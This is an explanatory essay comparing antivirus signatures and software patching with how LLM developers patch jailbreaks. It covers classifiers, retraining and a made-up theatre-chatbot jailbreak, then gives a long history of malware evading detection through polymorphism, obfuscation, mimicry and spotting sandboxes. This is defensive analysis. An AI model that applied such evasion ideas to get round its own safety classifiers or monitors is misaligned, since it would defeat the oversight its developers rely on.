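# Antivirus Signatures and Software Patches as Precedents for Jailbreak Patching

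## What is compared: virus signatures, software patches and model refusals

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model that gets past its safeguards, and a jailbreak patch is any change the model's developer makes to stop a known jailbreak. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in reply to a request, called a prompt. Their developers try to keep them from answering some requests, such as those for help building a weapon or breaking into a company's network. People keep finding wordings that work anyway, and when the developer learns of one and blocks it, they look for another.

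Computer security has two older practices of this sort. From the late 1980s, antivirus firms collected new viruses as they appeared and sent their customers the means to recognise each one. Software vendors repaired flaws in their own programs as people reported them. Researchers have since drawn lessons for the safety training of language models from the long record of how attackers responded to both practices. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also compares jailbreaks to software flaws in a footnote to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and adds that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch. But scanning for viruses and patching a program are different operations with different weaknesses, so the lessons for language models depend on which one a given repair resembles.

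### What a virus scanner does

Malware is software written to do harm on other people's computers. A virus is malware that spreads by inserting copies of itself into other programs or files. An antivirus scanner compares files with a database of signatures, either by going through the files on a machine or by checking each file as the user downloads or opens it. A signature is a fixed pattern, such as a string of bytes, taken from a known malicious file and used to recognise copies of it.

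Each time an antivirus firm receives a sample of new malware, its analysts confirm that it is malicious and pick out a pattern that harmless files are unlikely to contain. The firm sends this pattern to its customers as a new signature. When a customer's scanner finds a file with that pattern, it removes the malicious code, deletes the file or moves it into isolated storage.

Signature detection depends on somebody having seen the malware before. The *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, issued in 2013 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rates antivirus software as highly effective against known malware but much less so against malware tailored to a particular victim. Polymorphic malware automates the tailoring by changing its form with each copy while keeping the same function, so a signature from one copy may not match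 the next. CSF Tools' *SI-3*, a web page with the text of a NIST security control, includes polymorphic code among the threats against which signatures may not work. It recommends other kinds of detection as well, including behavioural detection, which recognises malicious software by what it does when it runs rather than by what its file looks like.

A defence can also wrongly block a harmless file or request, which is called a false positive. NIST notes that administrators of tools that inspect network traffic can write a signature for a new threat within minutes, but warns that a poorly written one will also block harmless traffic. A looser pattern catches more variants but is also likely to catch more harmless material.

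### What a software patch does

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker make it do something its owner did not allow. For example, an online shop might show any order to anyone who types the order's number into the address bar, because the programmer forgot to check who was asking. A software patch is a change to a program's code that removes a vulnerability, in this case by adding the missing check. If the shop instead blocked a list of known snoopers, everyone else could still see the orders.

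Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, use the word "patch" more broadly, to include changes that fix ordinary faults or add features. They write that an organisation can also respond to a vulnerability by accepting the risk, putting a firewall in front of the program, switching off the faulty feature, buying insurance or uninstalling the software. But only a patch, an update or an upgrade, they write, can eliminate the vulnerability completely without removing functionality. Organisations often can't patch immediately, because the vendor may not have written the patch yet or may have stopped supporting the product, or the customer may need to test the patch first.

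NIST classifies patches as "vulnerability mitigation" and antivirus software as "threat mitigation", and this is the distinction that matters for the comparison with language models. A signature matches a known bad input but leaves the machine unchanged, so the same file does the same damage if the scanner is switched off. A software patch removes the flaw that the input exploits, so disguising the input doesn't help the attacker, who has to find a different flaw or a way in which the patch fell short.

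Antivirus signatures and software patches don't replace each other. NIST points out that some malware exploits no vulnerability in the machine and instead tricks a person into running it. That leaves nothing to patch, but a scanner may still stop the file. A scanner can also protect a machine while the vendor is still working on a patch.

### How a language model refuses

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. A model consists of a very large set of numbers that determine which text it produces. The developer adjusts those numbers, using examples of harmful requests and suitable replies, until the model tends to decline such requests, including ones not among the examples. This tendency is spread through the model, which contains no list of forbidden requests that a programmer could open and extend.

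The same model has also learned to be useful and to follow instructions. In *Explained*, a November 2026 article in the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, Kumari traces jailbreaks to the tension between these aims and safety, because safety training may not cover every way of framing a request. She also reports Microsoft's observation that a model's output is not always predictable, so a prompt that fails once may succeed when someone alters or repeats it.

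Developers therefore add a safety classifier as a further barrier. This is a separate model, or a detector reading the main model's internal state, that blocks requests or answers it classifies as harmful. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system with both. A detector that uses little compute checks all traffic by reading the intermediate results that the main model computes as it processes a conversation. If the detector flags something as suspicious, a more powerful classifier examines the request and the answer together, because an answer in code words can look innocent without the request that set up the code.

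The response to a block varies. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's June 2026 model, the request goes to a less capable model. The developer also has to choose how much to block. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to stop some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this range of requests a safety margin. It therefore accepts some false positives, whereas an antivirus firm would normally count each one as a mistake.

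The system prompt, a set of standing instructions, is another means of control. The developer, or a business that uses the model, places it before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Anthropic also relies on restricting access and on monitoring use afterwards.

### What counts as a jailbreak

Some jailbreaks present the forbidden request as fiction or role-play, others hide its meaning in odd spellings or translations, and others approach it gradually over several exchanges. Many unlock only one specific behaviour, but a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Testing for one requires a numerical threshold for "most". The security research nonprofit FAR.AI sets it at more than three quarters, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

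The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden output. Anthropic reports that its first generation of these classifiers cut the rate from 86% to 4.4%. Such a figure applies to the attacks tested. A defence that stops every attack in an old collection may still fail against an adaptive attack, which is one designed or adjusted to beat that particular defence. Virus writers worked adaptively when they tested new viruses against the leading scanners before releasing them.

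### Three repairs to one chatbot

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak. "Fix" can mean at least three different operations, which an invented example helps distinguish.

Suppose a theatre with a long-running murder mystery puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot may talk about anything except who the murderer is. When a visitor asks who did it, the chatbot politely declines. Another visitor asks for a thank-you speech to the actor who plays the murderer, and the chatbot writes one that names the character in the opening line. The second request is a jailbreak, though a narrow one, and the theatre reports it to the developer.

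A developer can fix a jailbreak by updating a filter or classifier. The crudest fix is a filter rule that blocks any answer containing the murderer's name. This is nearly a byte signature and has the same faults. It misses an answer that gives only the character's initials, and it blocks the cast list. A trained classifier is more flexible. The developer collects requests like the one for the speech, adds harmless requests for contrast, and retrains the classifier to tell them apart. The classifier may then block a request nobody had reported, such as one for a birthday toast to the same actor, but it may also block a harmless request for a stagehand's farewell speech.

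Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff loosened a classifier that had been blocking too much. They rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, produced new training data from those rules, retrained the classifier and checked the result. Two months earlier, the company had retrained a classifier to be stricter after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says the stricter version blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often.

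The main model stays the same whether the developer writes a rule or retrains a classifier, so the theatre's chatbot would write the speech again if the filter were turned off. Both repairs therefore resemble an antivirus signature, although the resemblance is closer for a fixed rule than for a classifier that has learned from examples.

**Retraining the model.** The developer can instead train the chatbot's model further on the request for the speech and many variations of it, each paired with a polite refusal. The model then declines the request itself, without a filter. This is most like a software patch, because it changes the thing that failed. But it is less clear than with a software patch that the flaw is gone. The model still contains the ending of the play, and the developer cannot point to a missing check and show that it is now in place, as the online shop's programmer could.

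Researchers have tried smaller changes than full retraining. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) attaches a small trained add-on to a model and presents it as a patch. On Gemma-9B, three attack methods succeeded every time without the add-on and never with it. But the paper describes the model without the add-on as unaligned, so the experiment is better evidence that an add-on can add refusals to a model that lacks them than that it can fix a gap in a model that already refuses.

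*PatchBench* (2026), a test set for repairs made to a model's internal activations, starts from individual failures. It includes a case only if the prompt is clearly harmful and the model gave usable help, because a vague answer would make it hard to tell whether the repair had worked. Each case also keeps its original prompt, so that researchers can check whether the repair damaged the model's behaviour on similar requests. For the theatre, they would check whether the retrained chatbot still writes a thank-you speech for the lighting designer.

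**Changing the standing instructions.** The quickest repair is to add a sentence to the text that precedes every conversation, telling the chatbot not to identify the murderer in any form, including speeches and letters. This requires no training. It fits neither precedent well, but it most resembles a configuration change, such as switching off a vulnerable service until the vendor has a patch ready. NIST groups configuration changes with patches, so this repair belongs on the software-patch side, as a stopgap. It is less certain to work than switching off a service, though, because the model responds to the new sentence along with whatever the next visitor types.

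### How the parts correspond

The table matches the parts of antivirus signatures and software patching with those of jailbreak patching. A match is doubtful where a model's refusal may work differently from a virus scanner or a buggy program.

| Computer security | Language models | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious file | Jailbreak prompt | Doubtful |
| Signature | Filter rule | Close for a fixed rule, doubtful for a trained classifier |
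| Vulnerability | Gap in refusal | Doubtful |
| Software patch | Retraining the model | Doubtful |
| Harmless file blocked | Harmless request blocked | Close |
| Antivirus vendor | Model developer | Doubtful |

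## 1987 to 2007: byte signatures and the viruses that changed their form

Several companies released their first antivirus programs in 1987, and byte signatures worked well for some years. Early viruses that infected program files copied themselves exactly, so a string of bytes from one copy appeared in every other copy. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes the first scanners as little more than search programs that read every program file on the computer from beginning to end.

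This was slow on the computers of the time, so the companies looked for shortcuts. Most viruses were smaller than 4 kilobytes and attached themselves to the beginning or end of a program, so a scanner could find nearly all of them by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each file. Later scanners read only the instructions that the computer would run first when it started the program, because almost every virus took control there. Both shortcuts relied on how viruses were usually written, which virus writers could change.

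### Choosing the bytes

At first, analysts chose signatures by eye. They translated the virus into readable instructions, set aside the parts that seemed likely to differ between copies, and picked a passage that looked unusual. By the early 1990s, new viruses were arriving too fast for this. *Methods and apparatus for evaluating and extracting signatures of computer viruses*, Kephart's IBM patent based on an application filed in January 1993, describes how a computer could choose the signatures.

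The procedure starts by running an infected program on an isolated machine and letting the virus infect some decoy files. Comparing the copies of the virus then shows which bytes stay the same. The procedure keeps the instructions among these bytes and drops the data, such as messages and numerical constants, because a virus writer can easily alter data. Every remaining run of consecutive bytes of a chosen length, usually between 12 and 36, is a candidate signature.

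The harder part is estimating how often each candidate would occur in harmless software. A byte can take 256 values, so there are 256^24, or about 6 × 10^57, possible 24-byte strings, and even the largest collection of programs contains hardly any of them. A direct count would therefore give zero for almost every candidate, including some that could easily appear in new harmless programs.

Kephart gets round this by counting much shorter strings, with a maximum length of three to eight bytes, and building up the estimate for the long string from those. The method takes two overlapping strings, multiplies their frequencies and divides by the frequency of the part they have in common. For three bytes A, B and C, this is:

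p(ABC) ≈ p(AB) × p(BC) / p(B)

Suppose, with invented figures, that AB occurs at one position in 1,000, BC at one in 2,000 and B at one in 100. The estimate for ABC is then one in 20,000. Repeating the step extends the estimate to the whole signature.

The procedure also needs a frequency cut-off, above which it rejects a candidate as too common. To find one, it divides a collection of harmless programs into three parts. It draws several thousand random strings from the first part, estimates their frequency from the second, and checks whether they occur in the third. For each possible cut-off, this gives the share of accepted strings that turn up in harmless software. Kephart wanted that share to be well under 1%. But the cut-off also had to let through at least 5% to 25% of the usable strings, so that almost any virus would contain an acceptable signature.

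A signature can also tolerate a few wrong bytes, which helps it detect slightly changed versions of the virus. A 24-byte signature that allows up to two wrong bytes matches about 18 million strings instead of one. The procedure therefore recalculates the false-positive probability for the looser match, and the user can decide how much tolerance to allow. IBM later included a version of this statistical method in its own antivirus product.

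### Getting the signature to the customer

Kephart also points to the delay between a virus's first appearance and when a substantial share of users have its signature. Microsoft Anti-Virus, which came with the MS-DOS 6.0 operating system in March 1993, is an extreme case. It could recognise 1,234 viruses but could not update itself, so users had to download new signatures from an electronic bulletin board and install them by hand.

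The last update came out in June 1996 and raised the total to 2,371. The number of known viruses had passed 5,000 by January 1995, according to the trade magazine Virus Bulletin (1995), and 10,000 by November 1996, according to Nachenberg. Even with every update installed, the scanner could therefore detect fewer than a quarter of the viruses known at the end of 1996. It probably missed a smaller share of actual infections, because many known viruses existed only in researchers' collections.

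As a partial substitute for updates, Microsoft's program could record a checksum, a short number calculated from a file's contents, and warn the user if the file later changed. This works on viruses that nobody has seen before, but installing a new version of a program also changes its checksum.

Other companies tried to shorten the delay. Symantec, which made Norton AntiVirus, issued signatures every month, online or on floppy disk. In another IBM patent, Arnold, Chess and colleagues describe a system that would automatically extract a signature from a new virus, add it to the database and immediately scan for it. A human expert would handle only the difficult cases. Such a system could protect the rest of a network soon after the first infection if the next copy of the virus still contained the bytes in the signature.

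### Encrypted and polymorphic viruses

Virus writers first evaded signatures by encrypting their viruses. An encrypted virus consists of a scrambled body and a short decryptor, which unscrambles the body when the infected program runs. The virus scrambles each new copy with a different key, so a signature taken from the body of one copy doesn't match the next.

The decryptor had to stay unencrypted so that the computer could run it, and it was the same in every copy, so antivirus companies took their signatures from it. According to Nachenberg, most decryptors contained at least 10 to 15 distinctive bytes. That was usually enough, but such short signatures were more likely to match a harmless program or the wrong virus. The companies added a second check, in which the scanner tried to undo a few simple kinds of encryption and looked for the virus underneath.

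Virus writers next gave each virus several possible decryptors (ITPro Today, *The Evolution of Virus Encryption*, 2003). Antivirus vendors responded by adding wildcards to their signatures, positions that match any byte. Wildcards could handle a few different decryptors, but some viruses could soon generate a new one for every copy.

Mark Washburn wrote the first known polymorphic virus, called 1260, in 1990. A polymorphic virus contains a mutation engine, which writes a new decryptor each time the virus infects a file. Every decryptor does the same job with different instructions. The body of the virus does not change, but it is encrypted, so a scanner has no constant string to search for. Nachenberg writes that some engines could produce "billions of billions of billions" of decryptors.

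The engine cannot alter bytes at random, because that would usually crash the infected program and the user would notice. The engine's programmer has to work out in advance which instructions can replace which others without changing the result, and this could take weeks or months for an elaborate engine.

Most virus writers never had to write their own code for changing a virus's form. Symantec's 1996 white paper *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* dates the first widespread polymorphic infections to 1991, with the viruses Tequila and Maltese Amoeba. In 1992, the author of Maltese Amoeba, who called himself Dark Avenger, distributed his Mutation Engine to other virus writers with instructions for using it. Others then released their own engines, and by 1996 researchers had identified 50 of them.

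Even so, polymorphic viruses remained a small part of the problem. They made up about 5% of the more than 8,000 viruses in Symantec's count, and only 20 of them were spreading in mid-1996. But two of those 20, One Half and Natas, were among the 20 most common viruses of any kind in a survey that year.

Polymorphic viruses also took up a disproportionate amount of the defenders' time. Analysts at first wrote a separate detection program for each one, designed to look for the kinds of instruction sequences its engine produced. Each program could take days or months to write and was prone to error, because some engines' decryptors were hard to tell from legitimate code and different engines often produced similar decryptors.

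### Letting the virus decrypt itself

Running the suspect file was a better way to detect polymorphic viruses. Such a virus has to decrypt its body before it can do anything, and the decrypted body is the same in every copy. In the mid-1990s, several antivirus companies built an emulator, a program that imitates a computer, into their scanners. The scanner runs a suspect file in the emulator, where it cannot harm the real machine. Once the virus has decrypted its body, the scanner searches the emulator's memory for an ordinary signature from that body.

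Nachenberg calls this technique generic decryption and reports that it cut the time to add detection of a new polymorphic virus from days or months to minutes or hours. A virus writer might therefore spend months on a mutation engine and delay detection by only a few hours. The technique also reduced false positives, because detection no longer depended on guessing whether unusual code was a decryptor.

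Choosing when the emulator should stop running a program was difficult. Most files are clean, and a clean file never reveals a virus however long it runs. Nachenberg estimates that running each program for five minutes would catch almost every polymorphic virus, but no customer would put up with such a slow scanner. If the emulator stopped after 15 instructions, a virus could get past it by starting with instructions that do nothing. Fred Cohen had already argued in 1987 that no algorithm can detect every possible virus without error, so no stopping rule could be perfect.

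Some scanners used rules of thumb. In Symantec's example, the emulator starts with an estimated 10% chance that the file is infected. It raises the estimate slightly when it detects behaviour typical of a virus, such as calculating a result and then discarding it, and lowers the estimate when it detects behaviour typical of ordinary programs. The emulator stops when the estimate reaches zero.

Such rules were hard to maintain because every detection depended on the whole set. According to the white paper, rules tuned to catch 500 viruses might miss 10 of them after a change meant to catch five new ones. Symantec's own product used a separate profile for each polymorphic virus or engine, so adding one did not affect the others. Nachenberg wrote the white paper and had developed the product, so the paper's claims that the product was superior deserve some caution. But the maintenance problem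 is a general one. Retraining a language model's classifier, unlike adding a byte signature, can weaken existing detections because it changes numbers on which all the classifier's decisions depend.

Emulation also had weaknesses. An emulator that imitates one model of processor may fail to run a decryptor written for another, and imitating about 20 models in turn would make the scanner too slow to use. Symantec's white paper predicted viruses that would decrypt themselves only some of the time, or only after a keystroke that the emulator never supplies. A few viruses could already resist emulation in 1996. Nachenberg thought that such viruses might be no harder to write than the existing ones, and that analysts would have to go back to writing a detection program by hand for each one.

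### Viruses that rewrote their whole body

Emulation relied on a virus's body staying constant, but metamorphic viruses rewrote all of their code when they copied themselves, for example by reordering instructions or replacing some with equivalents. Running one in an emulator therefore might not reveal any fixed string. Christodorescu and Jha (2004) add in *Testing Malware Detectors* that some of these viruses mixed their code into the host program's, so a scanner could no longer expect to find them where the program starts.

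Christodorescu and Jha tested how well three commercial scanners, Norton, Sophos and McAfee, coped with changes of this kind. The scanners had up-to-date signatures, and the test used eight viruses written in Visual Basic, including Melissa and Anna Kournikova. All three scanners detected all eight viruses in their original form.

The researchers then wrote a program that disguised the viruses without changing what they did. It renamed variables, inserted code with no effect, rearranged the written instructions while preserving the order in which they ran, or encoded parts of the virus. The program produced between 31 and 5,592 variants of each virus, and the researchers ran every scanner on the same set.

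They also worked out which part of each virus the scanners used as a signature. For four of the viruses, the table gives the signature's length as a share of the virus's text, followed by the share of variants the scanner missed.

| Scanner (signature / missed) | Anna Kournikova | Melissa | Lucky2 | Yovp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norton | 3% / 12% | 100% / 87% | 6% / 85% | 7% / 56% |
| Sophos | 41% / 12% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
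| McAfee | 100% / 75% | 23% / 5% | 22% / 53% | 20% / 38% |

When the signature was the whole text of the virus, the scanners missed 75% to 100% of the variants. Such a signature almost never matches a harmless program, but nearly any change to the virus stops it from matching. The scanners generally did better with the shorter signatures, missing 5% to 85% of the variants.

Even a short signature could fail. Norton's signature for Lucky2 was a single line, the one that copies the virus to another file. Every variant has to copy itself to spread, but Norton still missed 85% of them, presumably because it was looking for the wording of the line and the same instruction can be written in other ways.

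The scanners performed best against renamed variables and worst against reordered or encoded code. Christodorescu and Jha were surprised by the poor results on reordering, because a scanner could undo the reordering by following the program in the order it runs. Some signatures failed when a letter changed from upper to lower case, although Visual Basic is not case-sensitive.

The test covers only eight viruses in one language, and the researchers warn against using it to rank the three products. They also did not measure false positives, although they came across one while editing the paper, when the antivirus program on one author's computer flagged their table of signatures as a virus and quarantined the file.

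The researchers' method of finding the signatures matters as much as the miss rates, because anyone who could buy a scanner could use it and then change only the lines that made up the signature. Without access to the inside of the scanners, the researchers hid different parts of a virus and checked whether the scanner still recognised it, which let them narrow down the signature's location. The search was quick, since doubling the length of the virus added only about one test for each end of each piece of the signature.

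### The limits of reading code without running it

By this time researchers were building detectors that looked for what a program would do rather than for its exact code. They used static analysis, which means examining a program's code without running it. One detector looked for any program that finds the location of its own file and then copies that file elsewhere. Renaming variables or inserting useless code makes no difference to such a detector.

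*Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) tested how hard it would be to evade static analysis too. The researchers built a tool that rewrites a finished program so that memory addresses and other fixed values are visible only when the program runs. In one version, static analysis could recover a value with certainty only by solving a type of logic problem that no known method always solves quickly.

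They applied the tool to three worms, which are malicious programs that spread across networks by themselves, and ran four commercial scanners on the results. All four had recognised the original worms, but they missed the altered versions in eight of the 12 combinations of worm and scanner. Kaspersky and Ikarus missed all three worms, while McAfee and AntiVir missed one each.

The four remaining detections relied at least partly on signatures from the worms' data, which the tool had not changed. When the researchers also changed the relevant bytes of data, those detections failed. Kephart was right to advise against taking signatures from data because it is easy to change, but such signatures still worked longer than the others against a tool that changed only instructions.

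The detector that looked for self-copying programs had also recognised all three worms beforehand, but it recognised none afterwards. Moser and colleagues found that it failed because it could no longer follow a program's path, identify the operating-system functions the program used, or confirm that the file the program located was the file it copied.

In tests on ordinary Linux software, the simpler version of the tool increased code size by 237% on average, and programs that made heavy use of the processor took about 50% longer to run. Moser and colleagues point out that the extra size and running time hardly matter to someone whose software runs on other people's computers. The rewriting was fairly reliable, with 11 crashes among 774 rewritten programs.

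Treating the disguise itself as a warning sign would produce false positives, because legitimate companies also disguise their code to protect it from competitors. The researchers recommended observing programs as they run, since most of the disguise has no effect by then. They had not seen their techniques in real malware, and the detectors' developers had not had a chance to adapt them to the tool. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reading code without running it is not enough, but it doesn't show how often malware got through in 2007.

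### A trillion forms of one program

Defenders who listed known forms kept losing ground because the number of possible forms grows much faster than the amount of code an author has to write. Suppose a malicious program has 12 places where the author can choose between 10 equivalent pieces of code. If the choices are independent, writing 120 pieces of code gives the program 10^12, or one trillion, possible forms.

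An antivirus company that added a signature for a million of these forms every day would need about 2,700 years to list them all. After the first day, its scanner would recognise a randomly chosen new copy one time in a million. If the author then writes ten more pieces of code for a thirteenth place, listing every form would take ten times as long.

If the signature comes from a part of the program that stays the same, one signature covers all trillion forms. Even a string that crosses three of the 12 places has only 1,000 forms, which a company can list or cover with wildcards. But these signatures produce more false positives, as do the signatures from short decryptors.

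The defences that worked against polymorphic viruses all relied on something that stayed constant between copies. Emulation exposed the body that every copy shared. In *Automated Extraction of Polymorphic Virus Signatures using Abstract Interpretation*, Chaumette, Ly and Tabary analysed the mutation engine instead. From a single sample they derived a grammar, a compact set of rules describing every form the engine could produce, and used it as the signature. They report no missed variants and very few false positives, but the method applies only to some polymorphic viruses and involves some manual work.

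By 2007 the volume of malware had made lists of individual files impractical. The testing organisation AV-TEST had 333,425 distinct samples in its database in 2005, and recorded 5,490,960 new ones in 2007 alone. It distinguished samples by a checksum of the whole file, so two copies of a program that differed by one byte counted as two samples. Much of the growth may therefore have come from variants of existing programs rather than from new programs.

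This history suggests that a jailbreak repair that recognises known samples will fail against automated variation unless it captures what the variants have in common. A request with 12 phrases that each have ten paraphrases has a trillion forms, so a filter rule against the exact wording of a reported jailbreak should stop very few of them. A classifier trained on many examples has a better chance, but only if it learns a feature that attackers can't easily change. The constant body of polymorphic viruses was such a feature for a few years, until virus writers learned to vary it too.

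## 1996 to 2026: from what a file looks like to what it does

By 2014, most malicious files were too rare for a signature to be of much use. Symantec's *Internet Security Threat Report* (2015) reports more than 317 million new pieces of malware in 2014, or nearly a million a day. The company's figure for 2015 was over 430 million (Loeb, 2016).

Like AV-TEST's earlier figures, these totals count distinct files, not attacks, and they can change sharply when a few polymorphic programs spread or disappear. New variants fell by nearly two thirds, from 669 million in 2017 to 246 million in 2018, according to Symantec figures in Statista's *Global number of new malware variants added annually from 2014 to 2018* (2019), but computer crime is unlikely to have fallen that much in a year.

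The number of victims who encounter the same file is a more useful measure. The American telecoms company Verizon (2015) found in its annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) that 70% to 90% of malware samples appeared at only one organisation. According to Dark Reading's *Verizon DBIR*, the data covered 170 million malware events, and four out of five variants lasted no more than a week. Verizon counted a sample as unique if it did not match any other known malware byte for byte. The figures cover only malware that some security product caught.

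Verizon warns against assuming that a previously unseen file must be part of an advanced or targeted attack. Criminals were making simple changes to the same programs to defeat signatures. Despite the enormous number of files, 20 malware families accounted for about 70% of the activity in 2014. A detector that could recognise what those families did would have far less to cover than one that listed their files.

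Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) gives an even higher figure than Verizon's. About 96% of the malicious files blocked by Microsoft's antivirus program appeared only once, on a single computer. But Stewart (2017), in *Stuck Between a ROC and a Hard Place*, counts encounters with malware instead of files. Threats that customers met only once made up 55% of encounters, while those met more than 1,000 times made up 26%. So about a quarter of encounters involved malware so common that one good signature could stop it more than 1,000 times.

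In May 2014, Brian Dye, a senior vice president at Symantec, told the Wall Street Journal that antivirus software "is dead" and not a moneymaker (Hackett, 2014, *No, anti-virus software isn't dead (yet)*). It still brought in 40% of Symantec's revenue, according to PBS. Dye estimated that it caught only 45% of cyberattacks, according to ChannelWeb's *Symantec admits anti-virus is dead*. That year, the malware detection company RedSocks found that antivirus software missed more than 25% of malicious files.

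The two estimates measure different things. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password may use no malicious file, so a scanner can miss the attack even if it detects every malicious file. Both companies also had something newer to sell, and Dye was explaining Symantec's shift from keeping attackers out to detecting them and responding. Verizon preferred the slogan "Signatures alone are dead" because antivirus products were still catching malware every day.

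### Rules about suspicious features

Scanners can apply heuristics, or rules of thumb, to both a program's code and its behaviour in an emulator. For example, they can look for instructions that insert code into other programs. If a scanner finds enough suspicious features, it flags the file.

Suppose a scanner gives a program two points for setting itself to start with the computer and three for changing other programs' files, and flags anything with five points or more. It will flag a new virus that does both, even though no analyst has seen it. But the updater for a legitimate office package may also do both, and it would be flagged too. If the antivirus company raises the threshold to six, the scanner stops flagging the updater but also misses the virus.

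Heuristics catch many new variants of old malware but are less useful against new methods of attack, because analysts base the rules on malware they already know.

### Learning what a program normally does

Another approach is to record how a program normally behaves and flag anything different, which requires no knowledge of past attacks. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, took the idea from the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones. They monitored system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open or read a file, because a program can do little damage to a computer without them.

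The method slides a window along the list of calls from a normal run. For each call, it records which calls come one place later, two places later and so on. Forrest and colleagues illustrate this with eight calls, looking up to three places ahead:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

Here "mmap" makes a file available in memory and "getrlimit" asks how much of some resource the program may use. The normal run produces this database:

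| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | |

Now suppose that in a later run the fourth call is "open" instead of "mmap":

open, read, mmap, open, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

This produces four mismatches. The first "open" is followed three places later by another "open", where the database has only "mmap" and "close". "Read" is followed two places later by "open" instead of "mmap". The new "open" is followed by "open" one place later and "getrlimit" two places later, and the database contains neither pair at those distances.

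Eight calls contain seven pairs that are one place apart, six that are two apart and five that are three apart, for a total of 18. Four mismatches out of 18 is 22%. A run of L calls contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs when the window looks k places ahead.

Forrest and colleagues tested the method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 messages of different kinds and recorded more than 1.5 million system calls. With sequences of six calls, the database needed only about 1,500 entries, and almost no new sequences appeared after the first 3,000 calls. The program's normal behaviour had to be stable for the detector to compare attacks with it.

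They then recorded seven successful break-ins, six through sendmail and one through a printing program with its own database. Mismatches made up between 0.3% and 4.2% of the pairs. But when two accounts were forwarding their mail to each other in an endless loop by mistake, the figure was 1.8%, higher than in three of the seven break-ins. No single threshold could have caught every attack and ignored the mistake.

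Forrest and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. They had not set a threshold or tried the method on a mail server in regular use, where false positives would matter most. They also expected it to miss an intruder who used another user's account, since the programs would then make their usual calls.

### Sandboxes, reputation and continuous monitoring

A sandbox is an isolated machine on which a security company runs a suspicious file and records what happens. It can give the file more time to run than an emulator on a customer's computer can. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes a system with several tiers of automated checks, including a sandbox. The sandbox records the files a program creates or deletes, the connections it makes and its attempts to insert code into other programs. A machine learning model then combines this record with features of the file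 itself.

On 24 October 2017, ransomware called Bad Rabbit spread mainly in Ukraine and Russia, locking victims' files and demanding payment to unlock them. Microsoft says its system needed 14 minutes to provide protection. Windows Defender could protect customers that quickly because it checked suspicious files with Microsoft's servers instead of waiting for the next batch of signatures.

File reputation systems rate a file without examining its code or running it. The security company records how many customers have the file, when it first appeared, where it came from and whether a known company has signed it. A web browser on millions of computers gets a good rating, while a file that nobody else has gets a poor one. Polymorphism therefore works against the attacker, because changing the file for each victim makes every copy look rare and new. A small software company's legitimate program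 also gets a poor rating on the day it is released, for the same reason.

Security companies also began to monitor programs for as long as they ran. In 2007 Symantec released Norton AntiBot, which checked running programs for harmful actions without using signatures. Symantec intended it to work alongside ordinary antivirus software, partly because it could not detect malware that was not running. Later products for businesses, called endpoint detection and response, send a continuous record of activity on each computer to a central service. Analysts can then trace an attack back to its start, even if no single step looked bad enough to block.

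TechRadar's *Microsoft says Windows Defender saved half a million PCs from crypto-mining malware* reports that on 6 March 2018, Windows Defender blocked 80,000 attempts to install new variants of Dofoil, a program that installs other malware. Defender blocked another 400,000 attempts over the next 12 hours. The variants were not yet in Microsoft's database, but monitoring caught them because they behaved like known malware.

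Monitoring also helps against malware that stores little on the disk. Dexphot, which appeared in October 2018, tried to place files on thousands of computers and changed those files every 20 to 30 minutes, according to Microsoft. It also used "fileless" techniques, which run malicious code without saving it as an ordinary program file, so a file scanner may have nothing to examine.

### Malware that behaves well

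To evade detection by behaviour, an attacker must disguise what the program does, which is harder than disguising the file but still possible. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested this on pH, a later version of Forrest's detector. They trained pH on a file server that handled hundreds of large downloads over two days, and checked that it detected a known attack on that server. They then padded and adjusted the attack so that its system calls matched sequences in pH's database.

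The new version of the attack produced no mismatches, so the detector would have missed it at any threshold. Finding a suitable sequence took a few hours once the search software was ready. It also meant changing how the attack did its damage, because some of the original calls never occurred in normal use.

Wagner and Soto ran only the list of calls through a related detector and did not build a working attack. They used one attack, one server program and one detector. Their test shows that mimicry was possible in 2002, but not how much skill it required or how often it would work against other programs. Inoue (2007) later named mimicry and false positives as the two main criticisms of system-call monitoring.

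Malware can also hide its harmful behavior while it is being analyzed. Sandboxes usually run on virtual machines, which are computers imitated in software, and a program can often detect that it is running on one. Symantec found that up to 28% of malware in 2014 checked for virtual machines. This was a more targeted form of a trick predicted in Symantec's 1996 white paper, which described viruses that would sometimes stay hidden from an emulator. The trick also limits the attacker, because many companies run their ordinary servers on virtual machines, and malware that stays inactive on those does no harm there.

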